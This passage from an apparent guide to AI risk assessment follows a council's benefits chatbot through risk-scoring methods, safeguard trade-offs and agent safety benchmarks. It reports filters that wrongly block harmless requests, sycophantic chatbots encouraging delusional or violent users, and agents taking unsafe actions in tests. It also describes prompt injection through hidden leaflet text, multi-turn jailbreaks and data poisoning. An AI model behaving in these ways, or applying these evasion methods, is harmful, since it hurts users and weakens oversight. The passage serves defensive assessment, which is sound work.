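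The usual reply is that limited budgets make ranking unavoidable anyway. If the council can afford to fix only ten problems this year, it will have to choose which ten, and without an explicit ranking the choice may depend on who complains loudest. A deployer also cannot guarantee that a language model will never do something. Making a leak a hundred times rarer costs money that could have paid for a Spanish-speaking adviser, so even with a rule that leaks must never happen, the council soon has to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

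The reply is convincing for outcomes that the deployer can only make less likely, but much weaker for the deployer's own decisions. The council can keep a promise never to sell the list, because only the council can decide to sell it. It therefore makes sense to set fixed limits on decisions and rank the remaining hazards, although people will still argue about which decisions to limit.

A ranking can include a rule that works almost like a limit. The American government's version of SSVC combines a vulnerability's effect on an organisation's work with its effect on public well-being, which can be minimal, material or irreversible. An irreversible effect on well-being makes the combined rating "high" even when the effect on the organisation's work is minimal.

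### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, try to put all kinds of AI risk on one scale from 0 to 1. They sort incidents, mainly from the AI Incident Database, into 29 groups of "vulnerabilities", a term they use broadly enough to include bias and false answers. Each group gets a likelihood L and an impact I, both from 0 to 5. A first formula turns these into a severity value U:

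U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

A second formula adds five modifiers:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the setting, G the level of regulation and oversight, T the technical exposure, E the public's access to the system, and R the risk that remains after safeguards. For a general-purpose public chatbot, the default values are C = 0.70, G = 0.75, T = 0.60, E = 0.70 and R = 0.60.

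Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4. Their product is 20, so U is 1 − e^(−2.4), or 0.909. This contributes 0.318 to the score. The modifiers contribute 0.105, 0.1125, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, a total of 0.4375. The final score is 0.756, which is "high".

Every group gets the same 0.4375 from the modifiers, so they don't affect how hazards rank within one chatbot. That ranking depends only on L × I, as it would in a much simpler table. Six groups, including prompt injection, leaks of personal data and demographic bias in training, all score 0.756, which is little help to a deployer who has to choose between them.

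The modifiers also restrict the possible scores. A hazard with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, and one with the maximum likelihood and impact scores 0.770. "Critical" starts at 0.85, so no hazard of a chatbot with these defaults can be rated critical, even one that could kill many people.

Muhammad and colleagues want the score to rise disproportionately for dangerous combinations, but their curve flattens towards the top. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.158 to the score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014. They also report that lowering R, the remaining risk, from 0.60 to 0.55 increased some scores by 0.02 to 0.03, although by their formula it should reduce them by 0.0075.

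The likelihoods come from how often people report each type of incident, so a harm that people rarely notice looks unlikely. Excessive trust caused by a system's interface has a likelihood of 0, even though the incident table lists two cases.

Muhammad and colleagues did not validate the weights, which they describe as a balanced default. They suggest that organisations could set their own, for example by expert judgement. When they varied the inputs slightly in simulations, the scores stayed close to the originals, so small errors in the inputs make little difference. The simulations all used the same weights, so they can't show that regulation deserves a weight of 0.15. A proper test would follow a group of systems and check whether the hazards with higher scores later did more harm. The third decimal place of a CORTEX score has no meaning, but CORTEX may still be useful as a list of things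 to consider.

### How far raters agree

Good evidence supports Khlaaf's complaint that security scores are subjective. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software weaknesses from 0 to 10 by combining an assessor's answers to eight questions in a formula. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four weaknesses each. When asked whether an attack would affect anything beyond the weak component, about 60% said no and 40% said yes for each of five weaknesses. Agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

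Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity level. Of the 118 ratings, 67 stayed the same. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official guidance while scoring did better. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to bring the score down to "low".

Wunder and colleagues chose questions and weaknesses that experts had found troublesome, so disagreement is probably smaller in typical cases. Most participants still considered CVSS useful, partly because everyone in the industry recognises it.

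In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people scored threats with a detailed rubric after practising on two examples. The researchers calculated severity levels from these answers instead of asking the raters to choose them. Pairs of raters ended up at the same level 92.3% of the time. The figure is not adjusted for agreement by chance, and raters agree more easily on a few broad levels than on exact scores. All the threats were also attacks on one system, so it is unclear whether the raters would have agreed as well about humiliation or lost trust.

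Experts may agree least about the most serious risks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated an AI's responses on mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with 0.46. The gap is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The study suggests that the experts differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought an AI should be. More careful scoring would not remove these differences.

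A large gap between two scores may have an innocent explanation. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) mentions a weakness that the bug-reporting platform Huntr scored at 8.1 ("high") and the US National Vulnerability Database at 3.5 ("low"). Low scores often depend on facts outside the original report, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code from the network, so the two assessors may have had different information.

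Rankings based on expert judgement can also differ greatly from those based on incident records. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top risks for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the experts' ranking with a large collection of incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident data, although its true place could be anywhere from fourth to eighteenth. Misinformation, which the experts ranked thirteenth, came second. Overall, the two rankings agreed so weakly that chance could explain the agreement.

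Neither ranking is obviously wrong. Security experts try to anticipate attacks that have not yet become common, while incident collections contain what somebody noticed and reported. A council that relied only on the experts would probably spend too little on checking ordinary answers, and one that relied only on the incidents would be unprepared for the forum post.

### Why STPA assigns no probabilities

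STPA avoids these disputes by not estimating likelihood. Its purpose is to find the conditions that lead to a loss so that somebody can design them out, and many of those conditions have no failure rate. For example, the council's stored copy of its website was working as designed when it supplied the old income limit. The council might estimate how often the government changes the limit, but that would not be a failure rate for the copy.

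An early guess about likelihood can also do damage. If someone calls a scenario improbable at the first meeting, the team may drop it before anyone notices that a nightly refresh would cost almost nothing.

The analysts still have to rank their scenarios. They can do this by the severity of the loss, then look for requirements that address several scenarios at once. For example, the line with the claim deadline and a telephone number would help after a wrong refusal, whatever its cause. Khlaaf treats STPA as a complement to risk ratings. The council could use STPA to find the scenarios, then estimate likelihood only where it has data.

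### Rating in practice

The council can use the same words for severity across all kinds of risk and describe likelihood differently for each. SSVC's "minimal", "material" and "irreversible" are a good start because they apply to money, health and privacy. The ratings below are invented.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot wrongly tells an eligible resident that she does not qualify | Material, or irreversible once the deadline has passed | 1 to 3 in 100 answers in English, 8 to 17 in 100 in Spanish | Staff found 6 errors in 400 English answers and 23 in 200 Spanish ones |
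| A stranger obtains part of another resident's conversation | Irreversible | The method is public, and there is no known attack | A forum post gives the words, and they worked in a test |
| The manager's target rewards firm refusals | Material | Present in every conversation | The chatbot's instructions tell it to give a firm answer whenever it can |

Ranges are better than single numbers because they show how much the council knows. The range for Spanish is wide because staff checked only 200 answers, and checking more would narrow it. Ranges for severity can reveal disagreements that an average hides. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that their median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but the experts differed sharply on the probability of a catastrophe. Two people on the council's team might likewise both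 rate a typical leak "material", though only one of them is thinking of a resident whose violent former partner is looking for her.

Raters should work separately at first, using the definitions and a few worked examples. If their ratings differ, they can compare reasons, which may resolve the difference if one of them knew something the other didn't. If they disagree about values, they should record both ratings and who made the final decision.

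Recording the reason for a rating also makes it easier to tell when the rating is out of date. If a risk is rated "low, because nobody has published a method" and someone then posts a method on a forum, anyone who reads the post can see which entry to change. If the entry were only a score of 0.438, they would first have to work out what the raters had assumed.

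## Choosing safeguards when requirements conflict

Suppose the council first addresses the leak that shows one resident part of another's conversation. Its security team proposes that residents sign in with their name and address, so that staff can trace and block anyone who abuses the benefits chatbot. This would probably deter some attackers, but it would also attach a name to every question about debt or disability, and residents who fear the authorities might stop asking. The security team would see its own risks fall, while the new risks would appear on the privacy officer's and the benefits office's lists.

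Many safeguards have side effects like these. A better design sometimes removes the conflict, but when it doesn't, the deployer may have to decide who should bear a risk.

### Explanations that help attackers

A bank's chatbot might tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned £2,000 more. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. It gives the applicant something to work towards, but it also reveals a point close to the line between approval and refusal. Someone who collects enough of these points can train a copy of the bank's model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses credit applications to illustrate this conflict between explaining decisions and protecting the model. A fraudster with a copy could test thousands of invented applications without the bank noticing.

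Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, attackers used 1,000 queries to copy a model trained on income data, and the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. In another, attackers copied an image classifier using gradients, numbers that show how the output would change if each pixel changed. Their copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 1,000 when the model returned only its answer. Members of the public don't need gradients, so a deployer loses nothing by withholding them.

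Explanations can also reveal personal data. If a bank trained its model only on people who had defaulted, anyone who could tell that a customer was in the training data would learn that she had defaulted. In a study of brain-wave recordings, counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of guesses about who was in the training data from 58% to 77%. But the risk varies widely. On one set of credit data, an attack correctly identified about 5% of the people in the training data while wrongly picking out 1% of those outside it. On some other data, it did little better than chance. Other attackers inferred a person's race or sex from an explanation even though the model had never received that information.

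Explaining less may do very little to stop attackers copying a model. In *Cutpurse*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a published attack on models that work with tables of data. The attack used LIME, an explanation tool that divides a number such as income into ranges and shows which range the applicant is in. Knowing the edges of these ranges improved the copies by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges are quartiles of some background data, so attackers with similar data can calculate their own. Lists of the most influential features, which are more useful to an applicant, gave attackers no systematic advantage.

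Magara and colleagues then built an attack that used no explanations. On models with continuous features, its copies were 7 points closer to the original than those of the published attack with full access to LIME's ranges. A bank that withheld the ranges would therefore have left its applicants less informed without stopping the copying. This result depends on assumptions that favour the attackers, who had similar data, knew the type of model and received a probability with each answer. An applicant doesn't need that probability, so the bank could leave it out.

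Other defences protect only against particular attacks. Oksuz and colleagues report that clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations reduced leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95%, and reduced usefulness by an average of at most 3.3%. In another study, small changes to explanations altered the accuracy of copied image models by less than one percentage point. Neither measure helps if somebody steals a customer's explanation and reconstructs what she entered, so the bank should protect stored explanations as carefully as the applications themselves.

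Most of the conflict disappears for the benefits chatbot because the eligibility rules are public. Explaining which rule a resident fails to meet reveals nothing secret about the model, so the council only has to make sure that nobody else receives the explanation.

### Protection that works better for some groups

Developers can make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, harder to fool by training it on inputs altered to cause mistakes. This adversarial training usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that the loss of accuracy could vary greatly between categories. Their image classifier's error rate on ordinary images rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Cats also gained less protection from attack. The original classifier got every picture wrong when the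 pictures were altered to fool it, and adversarial training reduced that error rate to 34.3% for cars but only to 82.7% for cats.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two groups of points, one tightly clustered and one scattered. A classifier draws a line between them and makes more mistakes on the scattered group. Adversarial training moves the line further towards that group, so more of its points fall on the wrong side. Later researchers developed many ways to even out the results, and *GF-Score* (2026) lists several. But these groups were kinds of picture, and adversarial training may not treat groups of people the same way.

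Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested this using people's census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their attacks altered numerical entries such as age and weekly working hours. The table gives the results for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for everyone else. Each gap is the rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

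| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with a fairness limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, no attack | 78.3% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, under attack | 62.8% | 74.2% | 71.1% |
| Gap in "high earner" predictions, no attack | 18.6 | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| Gap in "high earner" predictions, under attack | 24.2 | 18.9 | 9.6 |
| Gap in high earners correctly identified, no attack | 8.0 | 8.7 | −8.7 |

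Adversarial training stopped attacks from widening the gap in predictions but hardly changed the existing gap. Limiting that gap during training roughly halved it but lowered accuracy by about three points. However, the difference in the last row reversed, as the model went from being better at recognising high-earning men to being better at recognising high-earning women.

When incomes differ between groups, no useful model can equalise every measure of fairness at once. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are high earners, and a model must label 20 people in each group as high earners. Even if it ranks everyone perfectly, it will miss 10 of the 30 high-earning men. It will identify all 10 high-earning women, but it will also wrongly label 10 other women as high earners.

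Rivas and Frank ran each experiment only three times, and the last row varied by about five points between runs. The reversal in their simpler model was small enough to be chance. Adversarial training also widened that model's gap in correct identification from 12.2 to 17.3 points, although the gap in predictions barely moved. A security team reporting average accuracy or a fairness team checking only the predictions would have missed this. Before anyone trains the model, the deployer has to decide which errors matter most to the people affected.

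### Filters that block harmless speech

Public chatbots use filters to catch abuse and dangerous requests. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators on 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones, each in standard American English and five other varieties. The table shows how often NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged harmless prompts, and how often OpenAI's moderation service caught harmful ones.

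| Variety of English | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocked far more harmless requests in Chicano English than in standard English. OpenAI's service rarely blocked harmless requests but let through more harmful ones in most of the other varieties. Random spelling mistakes had little effect on NSFW-T's false alarms, so it was probably reacting to features of the dialects and not just to unfamiliar text.

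Better training data almost removed the difference. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter on standard English alone, its false-alarm rates for the other varieties differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference fell to about 0.1 points when 1% of the training prompts came from the other varieties (by a rough calculation, about 40 prompts for all five varieties together). The remedy may be less effective in practice, because a language model had translated both the training and the test prompts, and people write less predictably than the retrained filter's score of almost 100% implies. Bias can also enter through reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which these models were on average 4% less accurate on African American English.

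Wrongly blocked topics are harder to deal with, because people disagree about what a filter should block. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) reports that the controls blocked some anatomy homework and some historical analysis that quoted slurs. They also let through some medical advice that was unsuitable for children, so loosening the filter would have made that problem worse. A short, reliable answer to an anatomy question would avoid both problems more often than a refusal.

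Some filters also flag text about particular groups more often. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran Meta's Llama-Guard on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. It flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The sentences may have differed in other ways, such as how much sexual material they contained, so the identity terms may not account for the whole difference.

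Two students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that such filters flagged. The figure would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. But it suggests that somebody should read what a filter blocks as well as what it lets through.

Even a low error rate can be concentrated in a few subjects. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4% of a set of Wikipedia articles in the summer of 2025. It most often flagged articles on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, usually for violence. Articles about age groups, especially teenagers, were the next most often flagged. A history teacher might have material flagged every week while most other users never notice the filter.

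### Logs that expose the people they protect

A deployer needs logs to detect attacks on a chatbot and to find users whom an attack has misled. One odd message may mean nothing, but fifty variations on it in three days suggest that someone is looking for a weakness. However, a thief or a curious employee could read the same logs, and keeping them longer puts more conversations at risk. At 100,000 conversations a day, a deployer that keeps logs for 30 days stores three million conversations, and one that keeps them for a year stores more than 36 million.

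A deployer may not be free to delete users' conversations. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The users were not parties to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A company may therefore be unable to keep the deletion promises in its privacy policy, for reasons outside its control.

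Keeping only the conversations that a filter flags as suspicious would reduce the amount of data stored. But if the filter wrongly flags Chicano English more often, the deployer will store more private conversations from people who speak it. A better option is to record facts about the system, such as which documents the chatbot retrieved and which version of its instructions was running. Staff can often use these records to trace a fault without reading any conversations. They still need some text to recognise new kinds of abuse, so this reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

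### Age checks that collect identity documents

A company whose chatbot treats children differently has to find out which users are children. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations and introduced age checks. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate ChatGPT users' ages from how they use their accounts. It applies extra restrictions to users it judges to be under 18. Adults restricted by mistake can prove their age with a selfie through an outside company, Persona.

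Estimating age first and asking for proof later reduces the number of people who have to hand over a document or a picture of their face. But those who do are mainly people the system has misjudged, and what they hand over can be stolen. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord announced that an intruder had got into the systems of a customer-support contractor and that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their identity documents exposed. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age. Many of these users had presumably sent a passport or driving licence because an automated check had got their age wrong.

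The number of people exposed depends on the estimator's error rate. If a service has ten million adult users and the estimator misclassifies 2% of them as children, 200,000 people must prove their age or accept the restrictions. If it misclassifies adults from one ethnic group more often, its members will also hand over documents more often.

A deployer only needs to know whether someone is over 18. A separate checker could answer yes or no and delete the user's photo as soon as it has decided, leaving little for a later intruder to steal. Users still have to trust the checker to delete the photo, and some people have no suitable document or camera. If a service has little content that could harm children, the deployer may do better to make it safe for all ages and skip the check.

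### When the attacker may be right

The attackers discussed so far are people a deployer would reasonably want to stop, but some people get round a system because of how it treats them. A transgender teenager, for example, might reword a health question until a filter stops blocking it. A security log would record this as an attempt to evade a safeguard, even though the filter is at fault.

Tuovinen and Halunen argue that such cases complicate the guidelines' view of security as a duty to the people a system affects. In practice, security keeps the system working as its operator intends. This distinction matters little when the operator and the people affected want the same thing, as with the safe storage of medical records. When their interests conflict, a stronger defence also protects whatever the operator is doing to the people affected. Assessing a security measure therefore requires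 checking whose interests it serves.

Stickers worn on a hat can confuse facial-recognition cameras, and researchers have also defeated facial recognition with 3D-printed spectacle frames. Someone who wears such glasses to walk through a town centre usually has no other way to opt out of facial recognition.

Tuovinen and Halunen also give the public safety counterargument that a legitimate authority may operate the cameras under democratic control, in which case deliberately confusing them could count as a malicious act. The town may have voted for the cameras, and a person who disagrees can campaign against them instead of exempting herself. The glasses would also work for a stalker the police are looking for, and once somebody publishes the design, nobody can restrict it to people with good reasons.

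This is a strong objection to selling the glasses widely, but a weaker one to this woman wearing them. If the police are not looking for her, they lose little when the camera fails to recognise her. But some of the glasses that researchers designed make the software mistake the wearer for another person, who might then have to explain to the police where she was. Those are much harder to defend than glasses that only prevent recognition.

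The purpose of the system matters too. In one incident that Tuovinen and Halunen found in public databases, criminals beat the face check on a Chinese local tax system and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Nobody was watching them against their will, so the same kind of weakness only helped them steal.

Nightshade raises similar questions about artists' work. It alters pictures in ways people can hardly see, so that an image model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may draw cats when someone asks for a dog. Its developers at the University of Chicago reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's response to a single prompt, and that the damage spread to related subjects.

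Artists have few other ways to enforce a refusal. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that developers can ignore opt-out requests without consequences. In 2024 they considered the legal position unclear, but they argue that even if collecting the pictures is lawful, artists have no duty to cooperate. The altered picture is also harmless to viewers and causes damage only when a developer trains on it.

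However, that damage reaches people who took nothing. A small firm might build an educational product on the spoiled model without knowing where its training data came from, and its users would get the wrong pictures. An artist who posts altered work on her own website, with a clear notice refusing its use for training, can reasonably answer that the developer chose to ignore the notice. Her defence is much weaker if she uploads the work to a shared collection that invites people to train on it, because a developer who follows the rules would then suffer as much as one who ignores them.

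An analyst who finds people evading a system should ask why they do it before recommending a stronger defence. If artists are poisoning a supplier's training data, a deployer can ask the supplier whether it honours artists' refusals or pays for the work it uses. If the supplier began doing so, the attacks might stop, whereas a better detector for altered pictures would not address the artists' complaint.

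### A procedure for deciding

Ilari, Tiribelli and Caruso (2026), in *From AI security to ethical AI security*, argue that security measures need their own ethical assessment. One question they mention is whether to pay a ransom for stolen data, since paying might recover the data but encourage further attacks. Their framework starts from existing security measures and works back to the ethical principles behind them. They have not yet tested it on real cases, and a deployer who has to choose between two safeguards within days needs a shorter method.

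| Step | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Name who gains and who bears each risk | The groups that each option would affect, including people who never use the system, and how badly |
| Look for a design that avoids the choice | What each safeguard really needs to know, keep or block, and whether less would do |
| Record the choice and its reason | The option chosen, the evidence, and any change that should reopen the decision |
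| Say who may overrule it | A named role, the limits of its power, and how affected people can object |

The right to object matters because the people who set the rules may not share the norms of the people subject to them. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants examined software that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They thought the most important decision was how to define "sexually explicit", and asked whose norms the definition reflected. They also pointed out that queer creators could lose their livelihoods without learning what triggered a removal or being able to contest the decision.

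The conflict over logs is a good test. Suppose the council has found the hidden text in the charity's leaflet that made the council's chatbot turn residents away. The security team wants to keep every conversation for a year, but the privacy officer wants to delete each one as soon as it ends.

The security team and the privacy officer were each protecting different residents. If the council kept the logs for a year, it could find the residents whom the leaflet had misled and tell them to claim, but everyone who had asked about debt, illness or immigration would be at risk if the logs were stolen. Deleting the logs immediately would make those people safer, but the misled residents would probably never learn that they could claim.

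To find the affected answers, the council only needs to know which documents the chatbot used. It can keep that list for a year without keeping the text of the conversations. To reach the residents, it needs a telephone number or an email address, so the chatbot could offer to contact them if an answer turns out to be wrong. Residents who accept would leave their details in a separate system, under a reference number.

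Returning to the first step reveals a weakness in this design. A thief who obtained the data from both systems could use the reference numbers to link names to leaflet titles, which can reveal that somebody asked about a disability. The council could reduce this risk by giving different staff access to each system and deleting the contact details after the claim deadline. It still could not contact residents who leave no details, so it would have to rely on a notice on the website to inform them.

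The staff who look for abuse still want some text kept. The council might keep it for 14 days, because its records show that staff normally notice repeated probing within ten. The council would record that reason in the entry, along with a requirement to reconsider the period if an attack goes unnoticed for longer. Another council could reasonably choose seven days or thirty. The procedure can't determine how much privacy to give up for a faster investigation, but it lets residents see what the council decided and why.

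Finally, the council has to say who can change the retention period. During an attack, the head of security will want to keep everything, and people easily forget to lift a temporary order. The entry could let her extend the period to 30 days, once, with the privacy officer's agreement and a notice on the chatbot's page. After that, the software would go back to deleting conversations after 14 days unless both signed again.

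## Testing before release and recording failures afterwards

Once the council has chosen safeguards for its benefits chatbot, it has to find out whether they work. Tests before release catch some failures while they are still easy to fix. Other failures appear only when residents use the chatbot, so somebody has to record them.

### Ordinary, vulnerable and hostile users

A question like "Do I qualify for housing support on £1,400 a month?" only tests how the chatbot responds to people who ask clearly. Many residents will leave out their income or ask about the wrong benefit. A resident who has just lost her home may write that she can't see the point of going on, and it would be terrible to reply with the income limit, even if it were correct. Somebody else may claim to be a council engineer and ask for another resident's file.

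The right behaviour depends on the user, so the criteria for passing a test must too. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), has two sets of criteria. With a well-meaning user, the agent passes if it does the task safely or stops to ask about anything unclear. With a hostile user, it passes only if it recognises the user's aim and refuses, or stops before doing harm. If the council tested only with hostile users, a chatbot that refused everybody would get full marks.

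Passing every test is also weaker evidence of safety than people tend to expect. If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 0.6% and 500 conversations, that chance is about 5%, so after 500 tests without a failure, the council can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%. At 100,000 conversations a day, that could mean up to 600 failures daily. This estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but attackers look for conversations that nobody has tested.

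### HAICOSYSTEM

In *HAICOSYSTEM*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test how AI systems handle well-meaning and hostile users, long conversations and tools in combination. They prepared 132 scenarios in seven areas, including healthcare, finance and education. They wrote 21 themselves and adapted the rest from older datasets with the help of GPT-4o.

In each scenario, one language model plays a user with a personality and a benign or malicious aim, and another is the agent under test. A language model also imitates the agent's tools. The agent cannot see the user's aim, and the user cannot see which tools the agent has. In one scenario, smoke appears in the kitchen of a smart home and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire.

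A judge, usually GPT-4o, then looks for five types of risk.

| Type of risk | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Targeted | Outcomes listed in advance for that scenario, such as calling the fire brigade when there is no fire |
| System and operational | Security failures and unsafe automated actions |
| Content | Violent, hateful or sexual material, or content about self-harm |
| Societal | Misinformation, propaganda or unfair market practices |
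| Legal and rights | Discrimination, breaches of privacy or help with crime |

This is close to a combined analysis, because the judge assesses each conversation for ethics, safety and security together. A conversation counts as risky overall if the judge finds any of the five risks.

Zhou and colleagues ran each scenario with five different users on 12 models. That makes 7,920 conversations, although they also give a total of 8,700. They found risks in 62% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 49% to 71%. The agents misused their tools more often than they produced offensive content. Most of them did worst in scenarios that involved both a malicious user and tools.

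Testing with whole conversations also revealed risks that single messages did not. The researchers took 39 scenarios from three collections of jailbreaks and gave GPT-4-turbo either one message or a whole conversation. For the two older collections, whole conversations produced more risky behaviour than single messages, up to three times as much. The newest collection showed no such increase. The difference may be because OpenAI had already trained the model to resist the older prompts, so it resisted their familiar wording but not the same aim spread over several messages.

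The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so the 62% figure is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. GPT-4o also played the user, the tools and the judge, so its weaknesses could have affected all three. The overall trends were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced it as user and judge. People who checked 100 conversations found the simulated user believable in 92% of them, but Zhou and colleagues still warn against replacing real people with simulated ones.

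### Newer models and real tools

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a successor to HAICOSYSTEM that shares two of its authors, replaced the imitated tools with real ones in an isolated environment. It tested seven models on 356 tasks involving a web browser, files, program code and messages to simulated colleagues or customers. The judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, 53% with GPT-5 and 73% with o3-mini.

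These percentages exclude tasks in which the agent failed before reaching the danger. Claude Sonnet 4 failed early in about 40% of tasks, so it behaved unsafely in roughly 30% of all tasks. An agent that fails to log in to a website, for example, cannot leak a document from it. A deployer who sees a low rate of unsafe behaviour should therefore check how often the agent completed its tasks, and test again when a more capable model becomes available.

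Across the models, well-meaning requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user but in 86% with a well-meaning one. In HAICOSYSTEM, by contrast, well-meaning users often helped agents to avoid mistakes. The results probably differ because HAICOSYSTEM's users could supply missing information, while the tasks above hid a danger inside an ordinary request. Similarly, a resident might ask the benefits chatbot to send her landlord proof of her claim, and the chatbot might attach her whole file, including the medical letters.

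The automated judge, GPT-4.1, missed much of the unsafe behaviour. Two experts labelled 72% of a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labelled only 36% unsafe. It tended to miss cases in which the agent carried out an unsafe request without ever agreeing to it. HAICOSYSTEM's judge did better, with 90% accuracy in a similar check, perhaps because it had a list of good and bad outcomes for each scenario. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also used simple programs to check what had changed, such as whether a confidential file had become public.

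*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a simulated user who starts with harmless edits to office documents and later asks for a dangerous one. An agent fails only if it leaves a file in an unsafe state. Nine newer models failed in 44.4% of cases overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%.

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5.3 made unsafe changes in only 3.8% of cases when it ran inside one coding program, but it also did less of the harmless work. This is why Bisconti and colleagues include harmless tasks for comparison. Their setting is an office with known staff, so the percentages do not apply to a public chatbot, but a tester could try the same gradual approach on a chatbot that edits benefit claims.

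### Long conversations with vulnerable users

Some harm builds up without any single reply looking bad. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user had one of six aims, such as reassurance, emotional dependence or help with something risky. Three repetitions with each of nine chatbots produced 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

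A second model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The ratings were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. The chatbot's replies were less concerning when simulated users had the same six aims but no mental-health problem. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. In many of the worst conversations, the chatbot did something that would usually be kind. For example, agreeing warmly with a plan can encourage a nervous person, but it can also encourage someone in a manic episode to spend her savings.

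Behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on. This may be partly due to the test's design, because the simulated user kept pressing until it obtained a clinically relevant failure. Scores also depended on which models played the user and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 with Anthropic's models in those roles and 1.9 with OpenAI's GPT-5, though it had the lowest score of the nine in both cases.

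Human judgement was no more reliable. When 27 clinicians rated individual exchanges, their scores correlated at 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the automated judge. The judge's scores matched the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' scores matched each other, but this agreement is modest for a decision about someone's safety.

Ten exchanges are also few compared with weeks of daily use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations of users who showed delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement). When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. All the logs came from people who had already been harmed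 or drawn in, so they can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are, but they give testers specific behaviours to look for after the tenth exchange.

It would be irresponsible to test a chatbot on someone having a psychotic episode, so simulation or role-play by psychologists is often the only option. *SimAI* (2026) proposes a way to simulate such users but leaves open whether the findings carry over to expert role-play or real conversations. The council could rely less on simulation by asking staff who answer the telephones to act out calls they remember.

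### Microsoft's red team

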